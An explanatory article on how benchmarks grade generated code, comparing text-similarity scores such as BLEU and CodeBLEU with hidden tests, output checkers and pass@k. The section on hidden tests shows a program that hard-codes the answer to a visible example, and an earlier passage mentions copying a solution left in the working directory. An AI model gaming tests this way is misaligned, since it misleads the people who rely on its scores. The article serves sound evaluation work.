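# Grading generated code and structured outputs: running checks versus comparing text

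## What a grader decides and how it can be wrong

Language models write programs, database queries, schedules and data records. Most of what people know about how well they do this comes from benchmarks, fixed collections of tasks with automatic marking. Most tasks have many right answers, often an unlimited number, so the marking procedure has to judge answers that its designers never saw. Some procedures compare the text of an answer with a stored correct one, while others run the answer or use a program to check what it does.

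The *specification* is all the information a benchmark gives the model about what a correct answer must do, including any examples, file names and formats. The model then produces a *candidate*, which may be a program, a patch (a set of edits to existing code), a query, a plan, a record, or the state in which the model leaves a computer system. A *grader* turns the candidate into a verdict or a score. The *success rate* is the share of tasks on which the grader passes the model's candidate. Companies announce this number and leaderboards use it to rank models, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the grader.

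Graders differ in what they examine. Anthropic's practical guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent (a model that works through tools over many steps) that ends its run by writing that it has booked a flight. A grader that reads only this message can't tell whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The guide sorts graders into code-based, model-based and human ones, and puts both string comparison and software tests in the code-based group. However, these two methods judge correctness very differently. The term *verifier* covers software tests but not string comparison, because it means a grader that checks what the candidate does or satisfies, by running it or by testing it against constraints.

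*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two conditions for trusting a benchmark's results. Task validity means that a model can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that a positive result from the grader indicates success at the task. Grading errors are failures of outcome validity. A model that copies the solution from a file someone left in its working directory violates task validity, even if the copied solution works and the grader correctly accepts it.

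### One task, three graders

The specification for a small programming task might ask for a function that receives a list of numbers and a target, and returns two numbers from different positions in the list that add up to the target. Every list contains at least one such pair, and the function may return any of them. For the list [1, 4, 6, 9] and the target 10, both (1, 9) and (4, 6) are correct.

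The benchmark's author also writes a *reference answer*, one answer that the author holds to be correct:

```
def pair(nums, target):
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(nums)):
            if nums[i] + nums[j] == target:
                return (nums[i], nums[j])
```

It tries each number with every later number and stops at the first pair that works, so on the list above it returns (1, 9).

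Suppose a grader receives two candidates. The one-pass function goes through the list once, stores the numbers it has passed, and stops when the current number and a stored one add up to the target. It is correct and faster than the reference on long lists, and it returns (4, 6) on the example. The self-pairing function is a copy of the reference with `i + 1` changed to `i`, so it can add a number to itself. It still returns (1, 9) on the example, but given [5, 3, 7] and the target 10, it returns (5, 5), although the list contains only one 5. A *near-miss* is a candidate with an error this small, planted on purpose to test whether a verifier catches it.

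A grader that requires an exact text match rejects both functions, and would also reject the reference with one variable renamed. It correctly rejects the self-pairing function, but only by coincidence, because comparing text doesn't test for the mistake. Partial credit for similar text would make the grading worse here, because the wrong function shares nearly all its text with the reference and the correct one shares little.

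Suppose the author grades with a single test, printed in the specification as an example: call the function on [1, 4, 6, 9] and 10, and compare the result with (1, 9). The correct function fails and the wrong one passes, because the test has both common faults. It is an *over-specified test* because it requires (1, 9) where the specification allows either pair. It is also a *weak test* because it leaves required behavior unchecked, here the rule about different positions. Since the test is visible, the model could also pass it with a function that ignores its input and always returns (1, 9). Benchmark authors therefore rely on *hidden tests*, which the model cannot see while it works. Hiding this test would prevent that shortcut, but the one-pass function would still be graded wrongly.

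The remaining option is to check the property itself. The checker runs the candidate on many lists and confirms, for each, that the two returned numbers occupy different positions and add up to the target. It doesn't compare them with a stored pair, so the one-pass function passes. The self-pairing function fails if at least one test resembles [5, 3, 7] with a target of 10, where half the target appears only once and comes before any valid pair. This checker is easy to get wrong. If it only confirms that each returned number occurs somewhere in the list, it accepts (5, 5), because 5 occurs in [5, 3, 7].

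| Grader | One-pass function (correct) | Self-pairing function (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text match | Fails it, wrongly | Fails it |
| One visible test expecting (1, 9) | Fails it, wrongly | Passes it, wrongly |
| Property checker on many lists | Passes it | Fails it, if some list exposes the slip |

### Two errors and an ideal

A *false accept* is a wrong candidate that the grader passes. A *false reject* is a correct candidate that the grader fails.

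| | Grader passes the candidate | Grader fails the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate satisfies the specification** | Right verdict | False reject |
| **Candidate violates the specification** | False accept | Right verdict |

Software testers have dealt with the same two errors for decades. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls them "the miss" and "the false alarm". The more familiar term "false positive" is confusing because people who build benchmarks usually use it for a wrong program that passed, while people who hunt bugs usually use it for an alarm about a correct program.

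A grader that makes neither error passes every solution that meets the instruction and fails all the rest. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired set of tasks from real code repositories, counts a task as valid when its grader does this. Nobody can try every solution, so benchmark builders try a few informative ones. Dan and colleagues confirmed that on each released task the reference patch (also called the *gold patch*) passes and an empty patch fails. The empty patch is a *no-op*, a candidate that does nothing, and a sound verifier rejects it unless doing nothing is the right answer.

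Those two trials are worth running, but they are easy to pass. The single visible test above would correctly accept the reference, which returns (1, 9), and reject an empty function, which returns nothing. Yet it misjudges both of the other functions.

Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of the research, give the ideal a formal shape. Let *G* be the ground truth, an imaginary judge that is always right, and let *D* be the judge one actually has. For a behavior *a*:

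- *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*: whatever it accepts is correct, so there are no false accepts.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*: it accepts whatever is correct, so there are no false rejects.

A grader can easily be sound by failing everything, or complete by passing everything. Exact text match is close to the first extreme. If the reference is right, an identical copy is right too, but exact match rejects almost every other correct program. Barr and colleagues note that a judge cannot in general be both sound and complete, and that nobody can know *G* outside trivial cases.

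### Someone has to know the right answer

Testers need some idea of what the right behavior would have been before they can call a behavior wrong. They call the source of that knowledge a test oracle. According to Barr and colleagues, William Howden introduced the term in 1978. In a 1981 passage reproduced on the testing site DevelopSense, he allowed oracles to be as simple as tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of requirements. The *test-oracle problem* is the difficulty of getting this knowledge for a given input. Researchers have had considerable success automating the production of test inputs, but Barr and colleagues consider determining the expected behavior less well solved, and the bottleneck.

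In the pair task, for example, a computer can generate a million lists in moments, but a list can't serve as a test until something determines which outputs count as right for it. The author can run the reference answer on every list, but this yields only one acceptable pair per list, so the grader could reject other correct pairs. Or the author can write down the property that a correct pair must have, which requires understanding the task well enough to remember the rule about positions. A misunderstanding when writing either the reference or the property carries over into every later verdict. When neither is available, a person has to look at the output and judge.

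Oracles are also partial. Kaner's essay credits this point to Elaine Weyuker, who argued in 1980 that a full oracle is seldom attainable and that testers work with fragments of one. Someone who doesn't know the product of 1.465732 and 2.74312 can still reject 7,000,000 as the answer. Doug Hoffman later added the example of a program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4, which passes its test even if it took ten hours and something is badly wrong. A complete statement of the expected result would have to cover running time, memory, the contents of the disk, and anything the program printed or emailed, and nobody writes all of that down. Hoffman also describes a false alarm, in which a test expects a page to print within one minute but the page is late because another computer has just queued a long document.

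### Why checking can be cheaper than solving

Automatic grading is practical because checking an answer often takes much less work than finding one. A solver may spend an hour on a Sudoku that a checker can confirm by going through the rows, columns and boxes. The same is true of a harder version of the pair task, in which the solver must find any group of numbers that sums to zero in a list of whole numbers. In the list −7, −3, −2, 5 and 8, the group −3, −2 and 5 works, and two additions confirm it. Finding it by trial means going through up to 31 groups. A list of 40 numbers has more than a trillion groups, but checking one still takes at most 39 additions.

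Checking and solving are linked, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out. Anyone with a verifier can also produce answers by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the gap between checking and solving is the work of searching. Whether that search can in general be avoided is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

Checking an answer is often, but far from always, easier than producing one. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, while testing its benefits would take years. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that having more correct answers makes it easier to produce one, but a verifier still has to separate right from wrong near the boundary.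 *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) notes that a program may be fairly easy to write, while showing that it has no vulnerabilities can take exhaustive formal verification or a full audit.

Wei also describes how to make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a set of tests with ample coverage in advance, as benchmark authors do. The grader is then fast because someone has already done this work, and the author faces the oracle problem when writing the tests rather than during grading.

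When the candidate is a program, checking one returned pair takes only an addition and a look at two positions, but the specification covers every possible list, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets such a requirement. Tests sample a few inputs, and the grader extrapolates to the rest. Plans and schedules can be easier to grade because the candidate is itself the answer. A checker can often go through all the constraints and establish that the answer is *feasible*, meaning that it satisfies every one of them, whether or not a better answer exists.

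So a grader always stands in for the specification. It replaces a requirement in words with something a machine can evaluate, such as a stored text, a finite set of inputs, or the constraints its author thought of. To keep the grader close to the specification, Anthropic advises that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description, and that two experts should independently reach the same verdict. The specification can also fall short of what the user wants. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem, found a loophole in the airline's policy. Its solution served the customer better but failed the evaluation as written.

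### From matching text to running code

Running generated code became the normal way to grade it only between about 2018 and 2021. Before that, according to Fried (2025) in *Evaluation*, a set of university lecture slides, researchers mostly worked with short snippets and scored them by exact match or by BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences borrowed from machine translation. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, explain that most datasets came without tests, so researchers used similarity as a proxy. Researchers in programming languages were already judging synthesized programs by their inputs and outputs. Kulal and colleagues released 18,356 C++ programs with test cases, and accepted a generated program only if it compiled and passed both the public and the hidden tests. A year later Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*,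 reported that only 3.1% of their model's translations from C++ to Java matched the reference text, but 60.9% returned the expected outputs. Large benchmarks with tests followed in 2021. In May, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, supplied 10,000 problems and more than 130,000 test cases. In July, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, added HumanEval, 164 hand-written problems with unit tests (small tests of a single function). They still described matching against a reference as the predominant method for code models, and their main argument for tests was that human developers judge code that way. By October, *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* (2021) described BLEU and exact match as the metrics of early studies.

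## Comparing generated code with a reference text

Researchers kept using text comparison after the move to running code. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, Dristi and Dwyer (2025) searched the literature from 2021 to 2025 and found 93 papers that used one text-based score, CodeBLEU, in their evaluations. Text-based graders return a score that rises with the similarity between the candidate and the reference answer, but they differ in what they count as similar.

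### Exact match, edit similarity and BLEU

Exact match rejects so many correct programs that its results carry little information. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) reports results for ten models on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of small Python tasks with tests. GPT-4 passed the tests on 80.2% of the MBPP tasks but matched the reference on only 0.4%. Eight of the ten models matched no MBPP reference, so exact match couldn't rank those eight.

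Edit similarity gives partial credit. It uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other:

```
edit similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer text
```

Some versions count tokens instead of characters. A token is a unit such as a name, a keyword or a symbol.

BLEU counts shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. For each *n* from 1 up to a limit *N*, usually 4, the precision *pₙ* is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram earns credit only as often as the reference contains it, so writing `return` ten times doesn't help. BLEU combines the precisions in a geometric mean and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

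```
BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + ... + w_N log p_N)

BP = 1                if c > r
BP = exp(1 − r/c)     if c ≤ r
```

Here *c* and *r* are the lengths of the candidate and the reference in tokens, and each weight *w* is usually 1/*N*. Without the penalty, cutting a candidate short could raise its precision, since the single token `return` would match perfectly. For a whole benchmark, BLEU pools the counts from all outputs before taking logarithms, so the published score is not an average of the scores for individual programs.

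### A one-line example

Suppose the task is to add two numbers and the reference is `return a + b`. One candidate is `return a - b`, which is wrong. Another is `return sum((a, b))`, which uses Python's built-in addition function and is correct.

The reference has four tokens: `return`, `a`, `+` and `b`. Three of the subtraction's four tokens occur in the reference, so *p₁* is 3/4. Only one of its three pairs of neighboring tokens, `return a`, occurs there, so *p₂* is 1/3. The lengths are equal, so the brevity penalty is 1. With *N* set to 2, BLEU is the square root of 3/4 × 1/3, which is 0.5.

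The call to `sum` has nine tokens, counting each bracket and the comma. Three of them match, so *p₁* is 1/3. None of its eight pairs occurs in the reference, so *p₂* is 0 and BLEU is 0. With the usual limit of 4, both candidates would score 0, because neither shares a run of three tokens with the reference. Many implementations add a small constant to the counts to avoid these zero scores on short texts.

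Edit similarity ranks the two candidates in the same order. The subtraction differs from the reference in one of 12 characters, while the `sum` version has 18 characters and is nine edits from the reference.

| Score | `return a - b` (wrong) | `return sum((a, b))` (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Tokens shared with the reference | 3 of 4 | 3 of 9 |
| BLEU with *N* = 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
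| Edit similarity | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Longer programs show the same pattern. *CodeScore* (Dong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using bubble sort, a simple sorting method. One copy has `=` where the reference has `>`, so it doesn't run, yet its BLEU score is 0.961. A working version with different variable names and an early exit scores 0.204.

### Scores designed for code

CodeBLEU adds information about program structure. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, defined it as a weighted sum of four parts:

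```
CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_weight + γ × Match_ast + δ × Match_df
```

- BLEU is the ordinary score.
- BLEU_weight compares single tokens and gives the language's keywords, such as `int` and `return`, five times the weight of other tokens.
- Match_ast parses both programs into syntax trees, discards the leaves, where the names are, and takes the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate.
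- Match_df records which variable each value comes from, replaces the variable names with neutral ones, and takes the share of the reference's links that the candidate reproduces.

Ren and colleagues first set all four weights to 0.25. After trying other combinations, they recommended 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which puts most of the weight on structure. They show the benefit with a function that should return the variable `y` but returns `x`. Its BLEU score is 95.47 out of 100 and its syntax tree is identical to the reference's, but its data flow differs. But the structural parts don't help with `a - b`, because subtraction uses the same two variables as addition and the operator is one of the discarded leaves.

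Ten programmers rated outputs from 1 to 5 on three tasks to test the score. CodeBLEU's correlation with their ratings was between 0.970 and 0.979, compared with 0.923 to 0.967 for BLEU. Each correlation uses the average scores of only three or four systems, so these high values are weaker evidence than they appear. On the bug-repair task, all three systems had BLEU scores above 90, although they produced the exact fix for only 3% to 17.6% of the functions and averaged 1.4 to 2.0 in the human ratings. A repaired function shares nearly all its text with the broken one, so a system can score well without repairing anything.

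Unrelated programs in the same language share a lot of boilerplate, which raises the BLEU score between them. To reduce this effect, Eghbali and Pradel's *CrystalBLEU* (2022) removes the most frequent n-grams, typically the top 500, before computing the score.

Embedding scores don't require tokens to be identical. *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network trained on code to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. The network encodes the candidate and the reference separately, each together with the task description. CodeBERTScore then discards the vectors for the description and most punctuation, and measures the similarity of every remaining candidate token to every remaining reference token. Precision is the average similarity between each candidate token and its best match in the reference. Recall is the average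 similarity between each reference token and its best match in the candidate. The final score combines the two.

In Zhou and colleagues' example, the reference code finds the position of an item in a list. One candidate reports only whether the item is there, while another finds the position with a differently written loop. The first candidate is wrong but gets higher BLEU and CrystalBLEU scores, while the second gets a higher CodeBERTScore.

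CodeScore also uses a neural network, but Dong and colleagues trained it on programs with known test results to predict the share of tests a candidate would pass.

### How well the scores track correctness

In 2021, Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for their 12-billion-parameter Codex model's solutions to HumanEval problems. For each problem, they compared the scores of solutions that passed the tests with those of solutions that failed. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. *VerilogEval* (2023) shows the same overlap on two tasks in Verilog, a language for describing hardware.

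BLEU can rank models incorrectly even over hundreds of tasks, where its errors on individual outputs could average out. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues, 2022) compared BLEU scores with programmers' grades for five models on 472 tasks from CoNaLa, a collection of mostly one-line Python answers from the question site Stack Overflow. Each output received about 4.5 grades, on a scale from "not at all helpful" to "very helpful". Codex and an older model had almost the same BLEU score, 33.0 and 33.1, but the programmers' grades, converted to a 100-point scale, were 59.9 for Codex and 40.1 for the older model.

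Five models make only ten pairs, so Evtikhiev and colleagues created more by replacing between 1% and 30% of a model's outputs with better or worse ones. They checked whether each score agreed with the programmers about whether the models in a pair differed and, if so, which was better. BLEU disagreed with the programmers on 18% of pairs and CodeBLEU on 17%. ChrF, which compares runs of characters, had the lowest rate, at 8%. No score was reliable at the 95% level when two models were less than five points apart, and papers of the time often claimed progress on smaller differences. On a second dataset, code for cards in the game Hearthstone, CodeBLEU disagreed on 62.5% of pairs, but this figure is less informative because all the pairs came from two original models of similar quality.

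Embedding scores improved on this only slightly. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with HumanEval test results by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For Python, CodeBERTScore reached 0.42 and BLEU 0.39. The gap was wider for C++, at 0.33 against 0.11. Naik later found only a weak correlation of 0.16 between CodeBERTScore and passing the tests, using a different measure that isn't directly comparable with Zhou's. Edit similarity did slightly better, at 0.19. CodeBERTScore also had a tau of 0.72 with edit similarity, which suggests that the embedding model was largely measuring how many characters differed. It ranked some models in the wrong order. On HumanEval, WizardCoder-13B passed 2.4% of the tasks and had an average CodeBERTScore of 0.74, while StarChat2-15B passed 36.6% and averaged 0.50.

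Dristi and Dwyer isolated the cause by using 1,000 pairs of slow and fast programs that do the same thing, so a score that measured behavior would not vary with appearance. CodeBLEU and CodeBERTScore scores closely followed surface resemblance, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.88. The correlation was 0.59 for CrystalBLEU and 0.35 for CodeScore.

Dristi and Dwyer also divided each score's average on equivalent pairs by its average on non-equivalent pairs. A useful score should give a ratio well above 1. CrystalBLEU's ratio was 8.60 when the non-equivalent pairs were solutions to unrelated problems, which is how its creators had tested it. The ratio fell to 0.40 when Dristi and Dwyer used near-misses instead. With near-misses, all four scores had ratios below 1, even CodeScore, which was trained on test results. On average, then, each score rated broken copies above correct rewrites. The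 experiment shows that the scores fail on subtle errors that a person is also likely to miss. It doesn't measure how often they fail in ordinary use, because language models also make larger mistakes than these one-step mutations.

Measurements from 2026 give no sign that better models have removed the problem. *CONCUR* (2026) tests programs that do several things at once, and most models in it score between 0.45 and 0.58 on CodeBLEU. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 are near the top of that range. Two much weaker models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, score 0.47 to 0.50 although they rarely produce a working program.

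In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) studied decompiling, the translation of machine-level code back into a higher-level form. They generated 1,024 random C programs that each print a checksum of their intermediate values, and had Meta's LLM Compiler translate the compiled versions. They counted a translation as correct if it compiled, ran and printed the same checksum as the original. Correlations between text scores and correctness ranged from −0.13 to 0.35. For programs compiled without optimization, failed translations had a higher average single-token BLEU score (0.84) than successful ones (0.81).

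*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) tests text similarity as a low-compute way to find functions that behave alike. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the functions that behave differently, edit similarity found 14% to 27% of those that behave alike, depending on the programming language.

### The case for text scores

To grade code by running it, someone has to write tests and install any other software the program needs. Generated code may also delete files or contact other computers, so Chen and colleagues built a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A text score needs only a reference, and it works for any language. The summary of *CrystalBLEU* adds that BLEU can grade incomplete code, which matters for tools that suggest the next few words of a line.

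This advantage has shrunk somewhat. If the reference code runs, a computer can feed the same inputs to it and the generated code, then compare the outputs. Dristi and Dwyer did this with 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs per pair, using rules for valid inputs that GPT-4 drafted and the researchers checked by hand. The argument that comparing text saves work is therefore strongest when the reference can't run either, or when preparing the environment would take more work than the evaluation is worth.

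Another argument is that some failed programs are more useful than others. Evtikhiev and colleagues describe a task to remove empty values from a dictionary, a Python table of names and values. One candidate filters the dictionary but has a stray closing bracket. Another just lists all the values. Both fail every test, but a programmer could quickly fix the first.

In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) asked 49 professional programmers to assess a model's solutions to 12 HumanEval tasks each. The programmers saw each solution beside the reference and rated its accuracy, its usefulness as a starting point and the effort needed to fix it. Usefulness correlated at 0.94 with low repair effort and at 0.87 with accuracy. The programmers rated 90 of the 213 solutions that failed the tests (42%) at least somewhat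 useful, along with 75 of the 77 that passed.

Passing the tests was still the best single predictor of usefulness, with a correlation of 0.62. Edit similarity had 0.48 and BLEU 0.36. Dibia and colleagues then combined two of the measures:

```
combined score = min(1, pass + edit similarity)
```

Here *pass* is 1 if the solution passes the tests and 0 otherwise. A passing solution gets full marks even if it looks nothing like the reference, and a failing one gets credit for resembling the reference. This scoring method raised the correlation to 0.70.

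The study supports using text similarity to grade failures, but its design favors that conclusion. Dibia and colleagues deliberately chose many tasks on which tests and edit similarity disagreed, so 42% is not the share to expect in normal use. They also measured opinions, not time saved. The question about effort asked how hard it would be to turn the solution into a correct one similar to the human's, so the ratings partly reflect resemblance to the reference. Even so, edit similarity had a weaker correlation with the effort ratings (0.48) than the test results did (0.62).

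### Where text scores are still used

Code completion is the main remaining use of comparing code with a reference text. *A Deep Dive into Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Code Completion* (2025), a study of code from the messaging app WeChat, grades 26 models with CodeBLEU and edit similarity. These metrics are a reasonable estimate of how close a suggestion comes to what the programmer eventually wrote, but they don't establish that the suggested code works. *DevBench* (2026) reports test results as well as token similarity and how often the first line matches exactly.

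*Delulu* (2026), another completion benchmark, shows why the test results are needed. Its smallest model, with half a billion parameters, has an unusually high edit similarity for its pass rate. The benchmark cuts off that model's most rambling outputs after a set number of lines, and the short, tidy fragments that remain resemble the reference even when they use the wrong functions.

Text scores are harder to defend as the main evidence of correctness in specialized languages, where tests are scarce. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares models that write driving scenarios for a simulator. It reports text scores, the share of scripts that compile, and the share that produce a simulation. A script can compile and produce a simulation but still show the wrong traffic situation. Of these measures, only the text scores compare the script's content with what the user asked for.

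Text comparison is a sounder way to detect plagiarism than to grade code, because the goal is to find resemblance. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) applies CodeBLEU, CrystalBLEU and similar scores to this problem. A copied program with one new bug is still a copy, so a high score is correct.

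## Hidden tests for stand-alone programs

A candidate is easiest to run when it is a stand-alone program, such as a HumanEval function or a solution to a programming-contest problem, because it needs little other software. A test harness is software that runs the candidate on each input and collects the results.

### From a model's answer to a verdict

The one-pass function for the pair task is a convenient candidate to follow. A model might return it after a paragraph of explanation:

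```
def pair(nums, target):
    seen = set()
    for x in nums:
        if target - x in seen:
            return (target - x, x)
        seen.add(x)
```

The harness first has to find the code in the model's answer. An answer without code fails, whatever the reason. In *GVS5H*, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 five times on the 100 most recent hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. Nine of the 500 answers contained no code, and six of those were safety refusals. Fable 5 scored 90.4% on all the answers and 92.1% on those that contained code.

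The harness then compiles the program, or checks its syntax, and runs it in a sandbox. The sandbox that Chen and colleagues built for HumanEval emulates the computer's resources for the program, and a firewall blocks any network connection the experiment doesn't need. The harness passes in one input, such as [1, 4, 6, 9] with the target 10, and stops the program if it exceeds a time or memory limit, which for a typical contest problem is 2 seconds and 256 megabytes. If the program finishes, the harness compares its output with the expected one and moves on to the next input.

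*Idea First, Code Later* (2026) describes the verdicts in the standard contest procedure:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Compile error | The code doesn't compile or has invalid syntax |
| Time or memory limit exceeded | The program used more than the problem allows |
| Runtime error | The program crashed |
| Wrong answer | The program finished, but its output is wrong |
| Pass | The program gave a correct output on every test, within the limits |

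One failed test is enough to reject the candidate, and the harness reports the first failure. Partial credit would be misleading. If half the tests for a yes-or-no problem have the answer YES, a program that ignores its input and prints YES would get half the marks.

When tests have time limits, a correct program can fail because other jobs on the same computer slow it down. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran submitted programs more than 300 million times to check a set of tests, and reserved two processor cores for each run to keep the timing consistent.

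### Why the tests stay hidden

A contest problem usually comes with one or two worked examples, which clarify the format and let contestants try out their code. If the grader used only those examples, this program would pass the pair task:

```
def pair(nums, target):
    if nums == [1, 4, 6, 9] and target == 10:
        return (1, 9)
    return (nums[0], nums[1])
```

A program can cheat by containing the answer to a known example and guessing on everything else. *TestJack* (2026), a system for auditing coding benchmarks, treats test values copied into a program as a sign of this cheating, unless the specification requires those values, such as the exact wording of an error message.

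A program can also fit the examples by accident. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, had a model write up to a million programs per problem and discarded those that failed the examples. This removed about 99% of them, but tens of thousands remained for many problems, and these didn't all behave the same way on other inputs.

A program that always prints YES can pass hidden tests if YES is the correct answer to all of them. Li and colleagues therefore kept only evaluation problems with at least five hidden or generated tests and at least two different expected outputs.

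### Output checkers

A harness that compares outputs with a stored (1, 9) wrongly fails the one-pass function, which returns (4, 6). Contest organizers avoid this with an *output checker*, also called a special judge. This is a small program that reads the input, the candidate's output and the reference output, and decides whether the candidate's output is acceptable. The property checker for the pair task is one, although it ignores the reference output:

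```
def check(nums, target, output):
    a, b = output
    rest = list(nums)
    if a not in rest:
        return False
    rest.remove(a)
    return b in rest and a + b == target
```

The checker removes the first number before it looks for the second, so it rejects (5, 5) for the list [5, 3, 7].

Storing every correct output is often impossible. A topological sort, for example, orders jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on. Twenty jobs with no dependencies have more than two quintillion valid orders. Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, have several valid answers. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that 25.4% of the problems in their collection needed a special judging function.

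Many datasets had no such checkers, and Wang and colleagues list seven, including HumanEval, APPS and LiveCodeBench. They examined one of them, CodeContests, using human submissions already labeled correct or incorrect. On more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. The main causes were missing checkers and test inputs that broke the problem's rules. Checkers may be unavailable even when official tests are public. The USA Computing Olympiad publishes its test data and solutions, but *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports that experienced competitors had to write the input checks for 39 of its problems before an independent judge could use them.

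Decimal numbers need a tolerance. In most programming languages 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, which doesn't match a stored 0.3. Standard checkers accept an absolute or relative error of up to 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, depending on the problem. A tolerance that suits a distance can be too loose for a count. If the right count is 2,000,000, a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶ accepts an answer that is off by 2.

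Programs that use outside libraries raise further difficulties. *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) handles these case by case. Its tests simulate the reply to a web request instead of sending the request, and compare arrays with the array library's own equality function. When a task asks for random whole numbers from 3 to 5, the test checks that every number is in that range. This check accepts all correct programs, but it also accepts a program that always returns 3.

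Checkers can also be too strict or too loose. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to attack existing checkers with wrong outputs that looked right and valid outputs that differed from the reference. On 1,000 problems with special judges, the repaired checkers accepted 96.6% of correct programs, up from 95.5%, and rejected 84.0% of wrong programs, up from 82.1%. Human experts had to step in on fewer than 5% of problems, mostly those where checking an answer is itself hard, such as deciding whether two networks have the same structure.

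### Several attempts per task: pass@k

Models usually generate code with some randomness, so the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The measure *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes. Kulal and colleagues estimated it by drawing exactly *k* samples per task, but that estimate varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of samples, *n*, and count the number that pass, *c*. They use these counts to calculate how often a random group of *k* of those samples would include at least one that passes.

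Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. There are C(n, k) possible groups, and C(n−c, k) of them consist entirely of failures. The remaining groups contain at least one pass, so for one task:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Suppose 3 of a task's 10 samples pass and *k* is 2. The 10 samples form 45 pairs, 21 of which contain only failures, so the estimate for that task is 1 − 21/45, or 0.533. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

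A simpler formula uses the observed pass rate, 3/10, to compute 1 − (1 − 0.3)² = 0.51. This amounts to putting the first sample back before drawing the second, so the same failure can come up twice. The result would be exact if the model's true pass rate were known to be 0.3, but three passes in ten are only an estimate of that rate, and squaring keeps overestimates and underestimates from canceling out. For *k* = 2 and a true pass rate *p*, the simple formula is too low by p(1−p)/n on average, which is 0.021 for *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10. Chen and colleagues' formula has no such bias because it averages over all groups of *k* samples, and each group consists of *k* independent attempts that all fail with probability (1−p)ᵏ.

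Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is the score of someone who can pick the best of *k* samples because they know the tests, so a high score doesn't mean that a user would receive a working program. A version of their Codex model produced at least one passing program in 100 attempts on 77.5% of HumanEval tasks. When they instead picked one sample per task, the one with the highest average probability per token, it passed on 44.5%. More attempts also make it more likely that a wrong program will pass weak tests. Li and colleagues used a stricter measure for AlphaCode, which could generate any number of programs but submit only ten per problem, chosen without the hidden tests.

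### How many tests are enough

Suppose a bug affects a fraction *q* of all inputs, and the test author draws *n* inputs independently at random. Each test misses the bug with probability 1 − *q*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 1% and *n* is 100, that probability is about 0.37. Catching such a bug 95% of the time takes 299 tests. For any small *q*, the same detection rate takes roughly 3/*q* tests, or about three million for a bug that affects one input in a million.

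Many realistic bugs are that rare under random testing. The self-pairing function fails only if half the target is in the list. If each list has ten numbers between 1 and 1,000,000, and the target is the sum of two of them, fewer than one list in 100,000 exposes the bug. A thousand such tests would miss it more than 99% of the time. Small numbers work much better. There are only 125 lists of three numbers between 1 and 5, so an author can try them all, including [2, 1, 3]. For that list and a target of 4, the function wrongly returns (2, 2).

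The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. In practice many tests exercise the same part of a program, so the number of tests is a poor measure of how thorough they are.

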